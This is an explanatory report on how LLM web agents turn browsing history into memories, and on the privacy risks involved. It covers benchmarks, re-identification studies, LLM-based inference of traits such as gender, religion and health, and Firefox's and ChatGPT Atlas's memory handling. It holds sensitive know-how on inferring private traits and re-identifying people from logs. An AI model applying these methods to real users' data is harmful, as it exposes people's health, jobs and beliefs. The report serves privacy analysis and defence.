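# Privacy and bias risks of LLM web agents personalised from browsing history

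## How a web agent is personalised from browsing history

A web agent is a system in which a large language model operates websites to carry out a person's task. The person types an instruction, and the model reads the page, chooses a link to click or a box to fill in, then reads the resulting page and repeats the process until it finishes or reaches its step limit. Some agents drive an ordinary browser. Others bypass the visible page and call a site's functions directly, such as a search function that takes a line of text and returns ten products. Developers personalise an agent by letting data about the user change what it does. One source of such data is browsing history, the time-ordered record of what the user does on the web, including pages, searches, clicks and purchases.

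An instruction like "book my usual doctor" shows why developers want the user's browsing history. The user knows which doctor, clinic, website and time of day they mean, but the instruction leaves these out. An agent new to the user has no way to work them out, however good it is at filling in booking forms.

In *Persona2Web*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) built a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method) around this gap, and wrote every task at three levels of vagueness. The most explicit version of one medical task sends the agent to zocdoc.com, a booking site for doctors, to look for a female doctor near Southside Jacksonville. The next version replaces "zocdoc.com" with "my preferred website". The vaguest asks for doctors "in my usual area that match my preferred provider gender". Without the user's history, no agent completed any of the vaguest tasks. Of the two agents tested,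 AgentOccam tended to fill in a random or generic value and continue, while Browser-Use asked the user for the missing detail and stopped.

Most tests of agents start from blank accounts, so the problem never comes up. Jang, Jang and colleagues point out in *MyPCBench* (2026) that an agent can pass these tests without being able to find the restaurant its user orders from every Friday.

### What the log holds

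Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONATRAIL*, define a browsing history as a sequence of L entries with four parts each:

H = {(t₁, u₁, e₁, a₁), …, (t_L, u_L, e_L, a_L)}

Here t is a timestamp, u is the page's address, e is the page element the user interacted with (a link, a button, a text box) and a is the action, such as clicking or typing. Other researchers use coarser records. Kim and colleagues record a timestamp, a type of event (search, visit, purchase, booking or review), the object of the event and the website. *Large Language Models Empowered Personalized Web Agents* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of purchases and product reviews as the history.

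None of these formats has a field for why the user did something or on whose behalf. For example, suppose a bookkeeper named Robin let an agent log some browsing in the spring of 2026. Each row below represents one visit. A real log would be longer, since a session on a single site in Yang and colleagues' data has about eight steps.

| | When | Site | What the log holds | What the log leaves out |
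|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 2 March, 18:40 | Recipe site | Ticks "vegan", opens a lentil curry | Robin's partner is vegan; Robin is not |
| 2 | Thu 5 March, 08:10 | Clinic, page address containing "anxiety-and-mood" | Books Dr Hale, first slot of the morning | Robin's own treatment, which few people know about |
| 3 | Sun 8 March, 11:25 | Recipe site | Searches "dishes to bring to an iftar" (the evening meal in Ramadan) | A neighbour's invitation; Robin is not Muslim |
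| 4 | Tue 10 March, 10:50 | Job board | Filters for part-time work, opens a bookkeeping advertisement | Robin's employer has no idea |
| 5 | Fri 13 March, 21:05 | Baby shop | Buys a cot blanket, chooses gift wrap | A present for a colleague |
| 6 | Mon 16 March, 18:55 | Recipe site | Ticks "vegan", opens a chickpea stew | As in row 1 |
| 7 | Wed 18 March, 13:30 | Online pharmacy | Orders glucose test strips to a second address | An errand for Robin's father, who has diabetes |
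| 8 | Thu 2 April, 08:15 | Clinic, same page | Books Dr Hale, first slot of the morning | As in row 2 |
| 9 | Tue 7 April, 10:35 | Job board | Saves two part-time bookkeeping advertisements | As in row 4 |
| 10 | Sat 11 April, 17:20 | Recipe site | Ticks "vegan", opens a chocolate cake | As in row 1 |

### From log to memory

A year of such entries is too long to give a language model with every request, and most of it is irrelevant, so developers condense it. PACMEM (Preference-Aware Contextual Memory), which Yang and colleagues built to go with their benchmark, covers the whole sequence: record, segment, summarise, store, retrieve and act.

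Software records the browsing history by adding an entry each time the user does something. A language model then reads the recorded pages and clicks and splits them into segments wherever the user seems to have switched activities, so Robin's lentil curry and the clinic booking end up in different segments.

Summarising starts by putting back together the pieces that belong to one errand. A separate model turns each piece into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get lists pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity,

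cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which comes to 1 when they point the same way and to about 0 when they have nothing in common. PACMEM merges neighbouring pieces whose similarity exceeds 0.75 and lets the language model decide about the rest. The model then writes up each episode as a factual memory, with a title, the times, the page addresses and the sequence of actions. Row 2 might become "Booked Dr Hale at the clinic, 5 March", with the address attached, and the address contains the words "anxiety-and-mood".

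PACMEM then uses the factual memories to create preference memories. It links any two factual memories whose similarity exceeds 0.5, and the model writes a short description of the user's habits for each connected group, or cluster. These preference memories are derived memories, which are statements that a model infers from the history and that the system stores separately from it. Robin's might read "prefers vegan recipes", "sees Dr Hale, usually first thing in the morning" and "is looking for part-time bookkeeping work". The second and third are correct. The first is wrong because Robin cooks vegan recipes but doesn't personally prefer them, which the model cannot tell from the log.

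Clustering by connection can also group two entries that don't resemble each other, provided a third resembles both. An order for glucose test strips could join the clinic bookings because both resemble another medical page, and the model would then have to describe Robin's habits from a mixture of Robin's health information and somebody else's. Yang and colleagues found that seriously wrong memories accounted for no more than 2% of PACMEM's failures, but they tested it on invented users whose preferences are always consistent within a category, such as film genre, which makes the task easier than it would be with real people.

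The two kinds of memory correspond to two kinds of request. "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy" calls for a pattern, while "Show me the recipe I looked at last Tuesday" calls for one particular visit. Earlier memory systems for web agents handle neither well because they were designed to store reusable know-how. Yang and colleagues ran one of them, AWM, on a user who kept choosing the same category on a company's blog. The stored workflow preserved the steps for filtering the blog but left the category as an empty slot. This omission is a defect for personalisation, though it comes close to being a benefit for privacy. PACMEM's advantage over AWM comes from keeping the personal detail that AWM discards.

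### Retrieving and acting

When Robin types "book my usual doctor", the agent embeds the request and compares it with the stored memories. PACMEM takes the six closest from each pool, adds factual memories that match any date in the request, and has a language model grade the candidates from 0 to 10. It discards those that score under 5 and keeps at most three factual and four preference memories.

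PUMA (Personalized User Memory-enhanced Alignment), an earlier design for shopping sites by Cai and colleagues, works from the raw purchases and reviews and has a filter that PACMEM lacks. It first decides which of the site's functions the instruction calls for, and then applies this rule:

Mᵢ = Extract(TopK(M, sim(i, mⱼ), K), f)

M is the full set of stored entries, mⱼ is one entry (a purchase with its review), i is the instruction, and sim is the cosine similarity between i and mⱼ. TopK keeps the K entries most similar to the instruction, and Extract reduces them to the fields that the chosen function f needs. For a search, the agent keeps product titles, categories, prices and shops. For a recommendation, it keeps titles, categories and product numbers. For writing a review, it keeps only the user's past ratings and comments.

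The filter is meant to keep irrelevant material from the model, but it also has a useful side effect. When the model composes a review, it doesn't receive a list of what the user paid for things. However, the underlying store stays complete, and an entry's similarity to the wording of a request is only a rough guide to whether the user would want it brought up.

Systems also differ in when they consult the browsing history. Kim and colleagues tested two access schemes. Under pre-execution access, the agent queries the history several times before opening any page, uses the results to expand the instruction, and cannot consult the history again once it has started. Under on-demand access, the agent starts with the original instruction and consults the history whenever a step seems to need it. In one on-demand run, an agent looking for an online course first retrieved only the user's preferred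 platform, then later retrieved constraints such as the budget.

With pre-execution access, a missing detail or outdated fact spoils the entire run, while on-demand access depends on the agent noticing that it lacks something. GPT-4.1 personalised better with on-demand access, but the open models Qwen3-80B and Llama-3.3-70B did better with pre-execution access. Kim and colleagues compared the schemes only on performance. The schemes plausibly also differ in how much personal data they expose, since an agent that fetches everything first carries it to every site it visits, including sites that need none of it.

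In the last step, the agent acts. PACMEM adds the retrieved memories to the model's input as text, alongside the instruction, the current page and the agent's earlier actions, and the model chooses the next click. For Robin, it would open the clinic's site, choose Dr Hale and try for an early slot. In PUMA, the action is a function call, and the model writes the function's input, such as a search phrase. Cai and colleagues trained the model on pairs of these function inputs, one that had led to good results and one that had led to bad ones. In both designs, the model's input contains facts about the user as well as material from a website, and the designs rely on the model to keep those facts from reaching the website.

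### How well it works

PersonalWAB, by Cai and colleagues, is the only one of the three main benchmarks that uses the behaviour of real people. It takes the purchases and ratings of 1,000 users in five product categories from a public collection of Amazon reviews. It adds a profile of each user's gender, age, occupation and tastes, which a language model guessed from the purchases. The most recent tenth of each user's record is used for testing. The agent receives instructions, also written by a model, to search for or recommend a product the user liked, or to write a review resembling the user's own. It can call five functions and never sees a web page. If the right product appears at rank r in a list of ten, the score is 1 − (r − 1)/10.

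PUMA, on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.406 overall, against 0.355 for a GPT-4o-mini agent with no memory. Part of that lead comes from training, because a GPT model with PUMA's memory but not its training scored only 0.373. Accuracy in choosing the right function improved more, from 68.4% to 99.4%. In product search, memory made almost no difference (0.652 against 0.647), presumably because the instructions already described the product. The score for recommendations rose from zero to 0.054, which is still very low.

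Persona2Web tests agents on the open web, using 105 real websites and 50 synthetic users. GPT-4o wrote about 2,000 history entries for each user, covering one year. It spread the evidence of each habit over the months and worked cancellations and changes of plan into roughly a tenth of the history. A task counts as a success only if the agent finds the right site, applies the right preferences and finishes the job. With access to the history, the best agents succeeded on 13% of tasks.

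Poor personalisation explains only part of the agents' failures. Even when the query spelled everything out, the three strongest models succeeded on an average of 23.8% of tasks, compared with 7.8% for the vaguest queries. Most of the time, they failed at ordinary navigation. Other failures came from how agents used the history. One agent applied a preference for "4 stars and up" that appeared nowhere in the record. Another missed the user's favourite baseball team, which appeared in several entries, because none of them contained the words "favorite team". When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the written profile from which they had generated the history, so that it no longer had to infer the same facts, its best success rate rose from 13% to 27%.

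To produce browsing histories, Yang and colleagues had an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B carry out five to eight sessions on live websites for each habit of 200 invented users. The logs of those sessions became the history. On preference tasks that involve a single site, Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 1.89% of the time without history and 60.03% of the time with PACMEM. The proprietary models ran on only a quarter of the queries to limit costs, but Qwen3.6-27B ran on all 2,524, and its success rate rose similarly, from 1.96% to 53.61%. Tasks spanning two or three sites were much harder, and Gemini-3-Flash succeeded on 22.56% of them. Most of the single-site gain seems to come from having the history in any form, since plain retrieval from the raw log raised Gemini-3-Flash's success rate to 51.4%.

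When Yang and colleagues ran PACMEM with the same model on Persona2Web, it scored only 16.2%, so the 60% should not be taken as typical. Their own benchmark gives each user one preference of each kind, which never changes and is repeated across sessions, and it includes no impossible requests. Robin's history, with its cot blanket and test strips, is messier than that, and presumably so is everyone else's.

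All the models in these three benchmarks are older or smaller than the strongest at the end of 2026, so the success rates with history probably understate what a current agent could do. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the near-zero results without history, because even a stronger model cannot find a clinic's name in an instruction that omits it.

*AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.4, on 480 tasks in simulated versions of a shop, a discussion forum and a map site. The agents completed between 7% and 9% of tasks without history and at most 15.62% with retrieved history. When the researchers gave the agent the right preference, success rose as high as 82.92%. The raw recordings usually contained enough information to infer the preference, since two people with no link to the project identified it from them in about 86% of cases.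 However, a small model, GPT-5-nano, inferred the preference whichever model did the browsing, which put the agents at a disadvantage.

As a control, Shin and colleagues also gave agents the history of a different user, chosen for having opposite tastes. Gemini-3-Pro's score fell from 15.62% to 7.50%, about the same as with no history. The benefit therefore comes from the particular person's data rather than from having just any browsing record, which bears directly on privacy. The experiment did not test whether the history of a similar stranger would also help.

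Two other tests used stronger models, but neither isolates the effect of browsing history. Jang and colleagues simulated the desktop of one fictional user, which holds 10,746 page visits but also lets the agent look through the user's emails, bank records and food orders. Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 55.4% of 184 tasks on this desktop, and GPT-5.5 fully solved 29.3%.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, without giving them any history. Average task completion fell from 0.689 to 0.441 when simulated users put ready-made tasks into their own words. A small part of that drop is an artefact of the scoring, because in 11.2% of the runs that lost points, the agent stopped at the user's request. Only 24% of the agents' questions were about something the user had left out. Showing GPT-6 Astra the user's profile did not make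 up the loss. Recent models therefore still have trouble when people phrase tasks in their own way, and giving the models a description of the user may not fix this.

### Privacy in the benchmark papers

PersonalWAB, Persona2Web and PersonaTrail score whether the agent did what the user wanted. They don't measure what it disclosed while doing so, or whether it served some users worse than others. Suppose Robin asks an agent to book an appointment with Dr Hale, and the clinic's form has an optional "reason for visit" box. The agent would get the same score whether it entered Robin's symptoms or left the box empty.

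Cai and colleagues discuss the risks at the greatest length, in an appendix. They warn that personalisation can reinforce popularity bias, where already popular items are shown more and more, and can discriminate against some groups of users if the training data carry historical biases. On privacy, they worry mainly about security, because a history may contain sensitive information that others could exploit if it is unprotected. They leave privacy-preserving techniques to future work.

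Kim and colleagues used synthetic users. They note that a deployed agent would need data on real people's behaviour, which raises questions of "consent and data protection". They encourage later researchers to address these questions.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge the privacy risks of collecting real browsing histories and give them as a reason for using invented ones. They write in their ethics statement that building the benchmark on public websites, without real user data, "eliminates privacy concerns". That is true of the dataset but not of the method. In one of their worked examples, the invented user, a 22-year-old student with social anxiety, visits the online therapy service BetterHelp one evening in August. PACMEM stores the visit, with its date and time, as a factual memory about researching mental health advice, using the same procedure as for recipes and flight searches.

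## What a browsing history reveals about a person

A browsing history can expose its owner in three ways. A single entry may reveal something without any analysis, as in row 2 of Robin's log, where the page address contains "anxiety-and-mood". A model may also combine many entries to infer something that none of them contains, such as an illness, a pregnancy or a plan to change jobs. Finally, the whole record may identify its owner even with the name removed, because few people visit the same set of sites.

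Protecting Robin against one of these risks does little against the others. Deleting the page addresses from rows 2 and 8 would remove the words "anxiety-and-mood", but anyone could still look up what Dr Hale treats. Even a misleading entry can help identify someone. A model might wrongly infer from the cot blanket that Robin is expecting a baby, but the purchase still distinguishes Robin from everyone who didn't buy one.

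### Why a few visits are enough

Suppose a million adults in Robin's region use the web, and somebody obtains Robin's log with the name removed. The shares in this table are made up.

| Site in the log | Share of adults who visit it | Other adults expected to match so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Hale's clinic | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
| Bookkeeping pages of the job board | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| Vegan pages of the recipe site | 1 in 20 | 1 |
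| Baby shop | 1 in 20 | 0.05 |

The last figure comes from multiplying the population by all four shares:

1,000,000 × 1/500 × 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 0.05

The chance that anyone else in the region has visited all four sites is therefore only about one in twenty, even though none of the sites is obscure. The baby shop alone has 50,000 visitors.

The calculation assumes that visits to different sites are unrelated, which is too simple. For example, people who shop for baby products may also be more likely to look for part-time work, in which case the number of matches would fall more slowly as sites are added. But a real log contains far more than four sites, which would reduce the number of matches further.

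Starting with one region is also fairly realistic, because the log helps narrow the population. Olejnik, Castelluccia and Janc (2012) point out in *Why Johnny Can't Browse in Peace* that the language of the visited pages can reduce billions of web users to a few million. A local weather site can reduce those to a few hundred thousand.

### Uniqueness and re-identification in real histories

Olejnik and colleagues analysed 368,284 browsing histories, collected between January 2009 and May 2011 by a website that demonstrated a flaw in the browsers of the time. The flaw let a page test whether a given address was in a visitor's history, and the site tested about 6,000 popular addresses. Of these histories, 69% were unique, and the share rose to 97% among people with at least four detected sites. Checking just 50 sites singled out 42% of users.

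The evidence that histories stay the same over time was weaker. For people who returned to the demonstration site, the paper's abstract reports that 38% of the 50-site fingerprints were identical, but the body reports that 38% of users had a "strongly correlated" history. These visitors were also probably more technical than most people, and some may have cleared their history because they had just learned that websites could read it.

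Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020) used better data in *Replication*. They work at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and 51,977 Firefox users agreed to share their complete browsing for two separate weeks in the summer of 2019. The researchers reduced each history to a profile, the set of domains (such as zocdoc.com) the person had visited. Counting only domains on a list of popular sites, they found 48,919 different profiles, 99% of which belonged to only one user each.

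The 99% is a share of distinct profiles, not of people, so a profile shared by hundreds of users counts only once. By the paper's numbers, about 93% of users had a unique profile. The gap is wider when the list is cut to 100 sites. In that case, 92% of profiles were unique, but only about 56% of users had a unique one.

A unique profile is only useful for tracking if the person can be recognised again later. To test this, Bird and colleagues took each user's set of domains from one week, A, and compared it with every set from the other week, B, using the Jaccard index:

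J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score for two sets of domains is the number of domains in both divided by the number in at least one. The set with the highest score was the guess, which was right if both sets came from the same browser.

Among the 19,263 users who had visited more than 50 domains, the method re-identified about half when it used the 10,000 most popular sites. With only the top 100 sites, it re-identified fewer than 10%, even though most profiles were still unique. People's browsing changes from week to week, and profiles limited to 100 sites don't contain enough detail to compensate. The method worked best on the heaviest users, those with more than 150 domains, re-identifying about 80% of them in a pool of 1,766 people.

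These rates don't carry over directly to the whole web. The median user had visited only 34 domains, so the main test left out most of the sample. A tenfold increase in the number of users also lowered the success rate by roughly ten percentage points, and Bird and colleagues declined to say whether that trend would hold for millions of people.

However, the rates may well be too low for a web agent's log. The researchers used a single week of domains and ignored how often and when people visited them. The logs described by Yang and colleagues also contain full page addresses, clicks and timestamps, and an agent may keep them for a year.

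When Bird and colleagues replaced each domain with one of 281 subject categories, 97% of the profiles were still unique, but the re-identification rate for users with more than 50 domains fell to about 8%. Coarse descriptions therefore give more protection than the uniqueness figure suggests. A derived memory such as "Interested in cooking" would be coarse in this sense, but "Sees Dr Hale, usually first thing in the morning" would be too specific.

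Re-identification here means linking two nameless records. Learning the person's name requires another record that contains it. In Robin's case, the pharmacy order might be enough, since it went to the address of Robin's father.

### Inferring traits from the record

Researchers were inferring private traits from search logs, ratings and social media reactions long before language models, as *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) recounts. Staab and colleagues (2023) extended this to ordinary writing by having a language model guess things about people from their Reddit comments. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses an adapted version of their prompt. The adapted prompt casts the model as an expert investigator playing a guessing game and requests step-by-step reasoning followed by three guesses, without providing solved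 examples.

Comments differ from clicks as evidence because people often write about themselves. Purchases are closer to what a web agent stores. In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) studied 4,248 American customers who had shared their purchases and answered a survey. They used a simple classifier, not a language model, and gave it only the product categories each person had bought from.

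The classifier's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random person with a trait above a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was about 0.9 for gender, 0.87 for being 55 or older, 0.81 for being Black and 0.73 for smoking cigarettes.

For diabetes it scored only 0.61. The survey question covered the customer, anyone in their household and anyone sharing their account, so a healthy person with a diabetic partner counted as a yes. When Berke and colleagues kept only people who lived alone and didn't share their account, the score rose to 0.82. Robin's test strips raise the same difficulty, because they are good evidence that somebody has diabetes but don't reliably show who.

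Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, gave a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, descriptions of about 435,000 adverts that 891 Australian volunteers had seen on Facebook, and asked it to guess six of the volunteers' traits. The table compares Gemini's accuracy with the better of two baselines that guess from national population statistics.

| Trait | Language model | Baseline |
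|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 50% |
| Age bracket | 41% | 21% |
| Education | 45% | 27% |
| Employment | 62% | 57% |
| Party preference | 40% | 20% |
| Income bracket | 9% | 9% |

The baseline for gender is too low, which makes the model look better than it is. The paper's figures imply that about 64% of the volunteers were of one gender, so always guessing that gender would have scored about 64%. Some of the other baselines are probably also too low, because the volunteers weren't typical of Australia. The adverts are also an indirect record of behaviour. Facebook selected them partly from what it knew about each person, so the model may have been recovering some of Facebook's own profile.

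Newer models were better at inferring some traits, but even a stronger model can't infer much from a browsing record that contains little evidence. On a sample of 100 short sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash identified gender correctly 60% of the time and GPT-5 76%, slightly above the 74% average of six human judges. For income, GPT-5 scored 11%, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) provides the closest comparison with search logs. Zaman and Garimella collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people openly described themselves, and had Llama-3.3-70B guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. The model's weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both wrong guesses and missed cases,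 was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. These scores are well above those from always guessing the largest group.

Accuracy varied widely between people around these averages. The model misclassified half of the women as men and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. When the model is wrong about someone, their true trait stays private, but they may be labelled with a false one. This can lead to unequal treatment, which is discussed in a later section.

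For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches and YouTube histories. Searches revealed more about religion and income than chats did, while chats revealed more about age, education and voting. The comparison is rough because the group was small and included only 38 women, but it suggests that a search log can reveal more than chats about an attribute as sensitive as religion.

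*Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) also found that a language model inferred sensitive attributes from the behaviour of recommender-system users more accurately than random assignment or clustering did. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) inferred users' traits from the domains an agent visited, though the users were invented.

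### Matching a profile to its owner

PersonalWAB includes a test that comes close to re-identification, although Cai and colleagues designed it to check that the benchmark's model-written profiles fitted the users. They gave GPT-4o-mini one profile and the behaviour of five users, including the right one, and asked it which user the profile described. A random guess would be right 20% of the time.

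The test comes from *Apollonion* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tried it on customers of Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery and other services. A model wrote each profile from three months of purchases and comments, and GPT-4 then tried to match it to the customer's behaviour over the next two months. GPT-4 chose correctly 75% of the time when it had also written the profile, and 51% of the time when the profile merely listed the customer's most frequent and recent items.

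Cai and colleagues report that their profiles outperformed Apollonion's. However, they wrote each profile from the user's entire history, which apparently included the behaviour the model then had to match. The Apollonion result is therefore better evidence of how well someone can be recognised from what they do later.

A summary of someone's browsing may identify them even if it contains no name or list of visits. If Robin's agent deleted the log and kept only the memories derived from it, those memories might be enough to link Robin to a log held elsewhere.

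But picking one person out of five is much easier than picking one out of a city. Suppose that each wrong candidate has the same independent chance q of looking like a better match than the right one. For the model to be correct 75% of the time against four wrong candidates,

(1 − q)⁴ = 0.75, so q ≈ 0.07

In a pool of 1,000 people, about 69 of the 999 wrong candidates would then look like a better match than the right person, so the model would almost never choose correctly. Real users differ in how distinctive they are, so it would probably identify a few easily and fail to identify most.

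A list of 70 people is still useful to someone who has other information to narrow it down, and sometimes there are only five candidates to start with. If an employer finds a profile that mentions part-time job adverts and knows it came from someone in a five-person office, working out whose it is would be very like the problem in the test.

### The objection that companies already have this data

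Much of this is not new, since browser makers and advertising companies have held such records for years. In Bird and colleagues' 2019 data, Alphabet, which owns Google, had a presence on 9,823 of the 10,000 most visited domains, and Facebook on 7,348. The researchers could re-identify people using only the sites visible to either company almost as well as with the complete history.

These measurements show what the companies could do, not what they did, and browsers were already starting to block trackers at the time. Even so, the objection is largely right about identification, since simple set comparisons were enough to show that browsing histories singled people out in 2012.

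It is less convincing about inference. Chen, Tag and colleagues estimate that their method cost 223 times less than human judges and worked 52 times faster. An advertising company wouldn't gain much from that, because it already has trained classifiers that are cheap to run. The method helps people who have somebody's log but no such system. A suspicious partner needs only one log and a prompt, whereas Berke and colleagues needed survey responses from thousands of customers to train their classifier.

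Some large companies also infer personal attributes from customer data. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026) describes a system at a major Japanese bank that infers customers' attributes from their purchases. It has replaced a process in which staff read the records one customer at a time. The paper acknowledges that such inference resembles a privacy attack on the same data.

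A language model also writes its conclusions in plain words. Robin's employer could easily understand "is looking for part-time bookkeeping work", but not the string of numbers that an advertising system may store instead. Plain words also help Robin, who could read "prefers vegan recipes" and correct it if the agent shows its memories to the user.

The largest difference between an agent and an advertising company is that the agent can act on what it has stored. If an advertising company wrongly decides that Robin has diabetes, Robin will probably see some irrelevant adverts. An agent that has stored the same error could enter it on a clinic's form. It could also enter something true that Robin wanted to keep private, such as the appointments with Dr Hale. Depending on where the system stores the browsing history, the agent's provider may also have a copy.

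A language model can draw on general knowledge, for instance that people with diabetes use glucose test strips, but it can't recover a fact that left no trace in the log. In row 7, the only sign that the strips were for someone else is the second delivery address, which a model could just as easily take for Robin's office.

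## Where the history and the memories made from it are kept

When Robin opens the clinic's page, the browser adds the visit to the history on Robin's computer. A browser with a personalised assistant then makes more copies. It may send the page or its address to a company's server, where a model may turn it into a memory, and that memory may later be sent out again as part of a question to the assistant. Each copy is kept in a different place and for a different length of time, and different people can access it.

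Two companies have described these steps in enough detail to compare. OpenAI ran a browser called ChatGPT Atlas, a full web agent, from October 2025 until August 2026. Mozilla offers an assistant inside Firefox called Smart Window, which does much less on its own (Mozilla's examples are closing and organising tabs) but makes and retrieves memories in a similar way to Atlas.

### Firefox

Suppose Robin turns on Smart Window the day after the last entry in the log. According to Mozilla's help page *Memories in Smart Window*, Firefox may first make memories from up to 60 days of browsing or 3,000 items, whichever limit it reaches first. Unless Robin browses very heavily, all ten rows fall within these limits, so the first memories may draw on visits Robin made before deciding to use the feature. Firefox uses browsing from ordinary windows as well as Smart Windows, but not from private windows.

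Firefox sends this history to a Mozilla server, which returns short statements about the user. Firefox saves these on the computer as memories. One of Mozilla's examples is "Prefers vegan recipes and cuisine", inferred from visits to vegan recipes and restaurants. This is almost word for word the mistake a model would make about Robin. Firefox updates the memories after 30 new pages, or after as few as ten visits if the user's interests seem to have changed.

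Mozilla says that it keeps none of the history after processing and that only the user can see the memories. Even if both statements are true, the history still leaves Robin's computer, and a server that Mozilla controls holds a readable copy while processing it. Robin has to trust Mozilla to delete that copy, because nobody outside the company can see whether it does.

The memories leave the computer too. According to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, Firefox combines each question with any memories that seem relevant, and sometimes with text from pages the user has visited. It sends all of this to Mozilla, which forwards it to a language model run by another company. That company sees Mozilla's network address instead of Robin's, which hides where the question came from, but it could still read "sees Dr Hale" in the text it receives.

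A small model on the device first classifies a question as needing a chat or a web search. For a search, Firefox may use the memories to adjust the search terms. If Robin typed "dinner recipe", the search engine could receive "vegan dinner recipe" and would handle it under its own privacy terms.

### Atlas

Atlas kept its memories in a different place. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* says the browser sent the content of pages to OpenAI's servers, which summarised it and filtered out some kinds of sensitive data. OpenAI deleted the page content straight after summarising it. It then used the summaries to update "browser memories", which belonged to the user's ChatGPT account, and deleted the summaries within 7 days.

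OpenAI gave no expiry date for memories. The text of the clinic's page would have stayed on OpenAI's servers for a moment and the summary for up to a week, but a memory about Dr Hale could have lasted until Robin removed it. For most purposes, the memory is more revealing than the page text or the summary.

OpenAI's sample memories are also more specific than Mozilla's. One of Mozilla's is "Plans trips to Austin", while one of OpenAI's describes someone researching a trip to Big Sur and names several of the sites they used. Bird and colleagues' results suggest that naming the sites matters, since they could re-identify far more people from lists of sites than from lists of subjects.

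People with macOS 26 could have Atlas summarise pages on their own Mac, in which case the page content never went to OpenAI. OpenAI didn't promise that the resulting memories would stay on the Mac. Firefox does roughly the reverse, storing the memories on the device but making them on a server. A company could truthfully describe either arrangement as "on-device", so users learn very little from the phrase unless the company specifies which step happens on the device.

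Browsing data from Atlas could reach the server in other ways. Atlas's diagnostic logs could include the addresses of publicly known pages. When ChatGPT used a browser memory in a conversation, the conversation could repeat the memory's contents, and OpenAI stored conversations separately from memories.

### Filters for sensitive topics

Both companies try to keep sensitive information out of the memories, but they define "sensitive" differently. Mozilla filters by subject and gives health, finance and legal matters as examples. OpenAI mostly filtered by type of data, such as identity numbers, bank account numbers, login details, addresses, medical records and financial information. It also blocked all summaries on certain sites, including adult sites.

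A working subject filter should stop Firefox from storing a memory about Dr Hale. A filter for medical records might not, because an appointment page isn't a medical record and a doctor's name isn't an identity number. Neither company's description clearly covers Robin's search for part-time work, which Robin would badly want to keep from an employer, or the search for iftar dishes, which could produce a false memory about Robin's religion.

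The filters may also fail to keep sensitive visits off the server. Mozilla describes them only as a way to prevent sensitive memories, so the browser probably still sends the address containing "anxiety-and-mood" with everything else.

Lena Cohen, a technologist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, tested Atlas within about a week of its launch and found that it had stored queries about "sexual and reproductive health services via Planned Parenthood Direct" and the name of a real doctor, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025). According to the AI Incident Database, the first of these memories was about registering for those services. OpenAI responded that it had improved its systems and that Atlas wasn't intended to remember details of anyone's medical care.

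One person's test can't show how often the filters failed, and OpenAI changed them afterwards. But these were clear cases, since almost anyone would call a registration for reproductive health services sensitive, and the doctor's name is the same kind of detail as the one in Robin's log. Neither company's help pages give an error rate for its filters.

### Deleting a visit and deleting what it led to

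Deletion is difficult because a derived memory can draw on several visits. "Prefers vegan recipes" was inferred from three rows of Robin's log. If Robin deletes one of them, the other two still support the statement. Even if Robin deletes all three, the statement will remain unless the software has kept track of where it came from.

In Firefox, deleting the browsing history leaves the memories made from it in place, and the user has to remove them on a separate settings page. Turning off learning doesn't remove them, and the assistant keeps using them by default. Suppose Robin shares a computer with a relative and deletes the job board visits from its history. The browser's settings may still contain the memory "is looking for part-time bookkeeping work".

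Mozilla makes memories expire after a limited period unless the user's later activity suggests they are still relevant. That should eventually remove the memory of a one-off interest. It won't remove the false memory based on the vegan recipes, because Robin keeps cooking for the same partner and each new recipe adds support for it.

Atlas had the better rule of deleting the associated memories when users deleted part of their history. OpenAI warns in *Web Browsing Settings on ChatGPT Atlas* that refreshing the memories could take some time, and that some might disappear or appear to go back to an earlier date in the meantime. This sounds as if OpenAI restored an older version of the memories and rebuilt them from there, but it didn't publish the method. Deleting the history left the user's conversations in place, even those that had drawn on the deleted memories.

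In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether deletion works in practice, using chatbot conversations rather than browsing history. They invented two users with 83 personal details each, revealed the details in conversations with five chatbots, deleted all chats and memories, waited 48 hours, and then asked about each detail. ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 26.7% of its answers, Copilot in 23.8%, Replika in 13.4%, Claude in 0.6% and Gemini in none.

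ChatGPT disclosed details that included a bowel disease and a history of drug use. The researchers chose unusual details that a chatbot would be unlikely to guess. However, the individual percentages are uncertain. When the researchers instead supplied the details in pasted text containing words like "remember", Copilot's rate after deletion was only 1.9%. The researchers also can't tell from a 48-hour wait whether a company never deletes data or deletes it slowly. OpenAI tells users that deletions take time to spread through its systems and that it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

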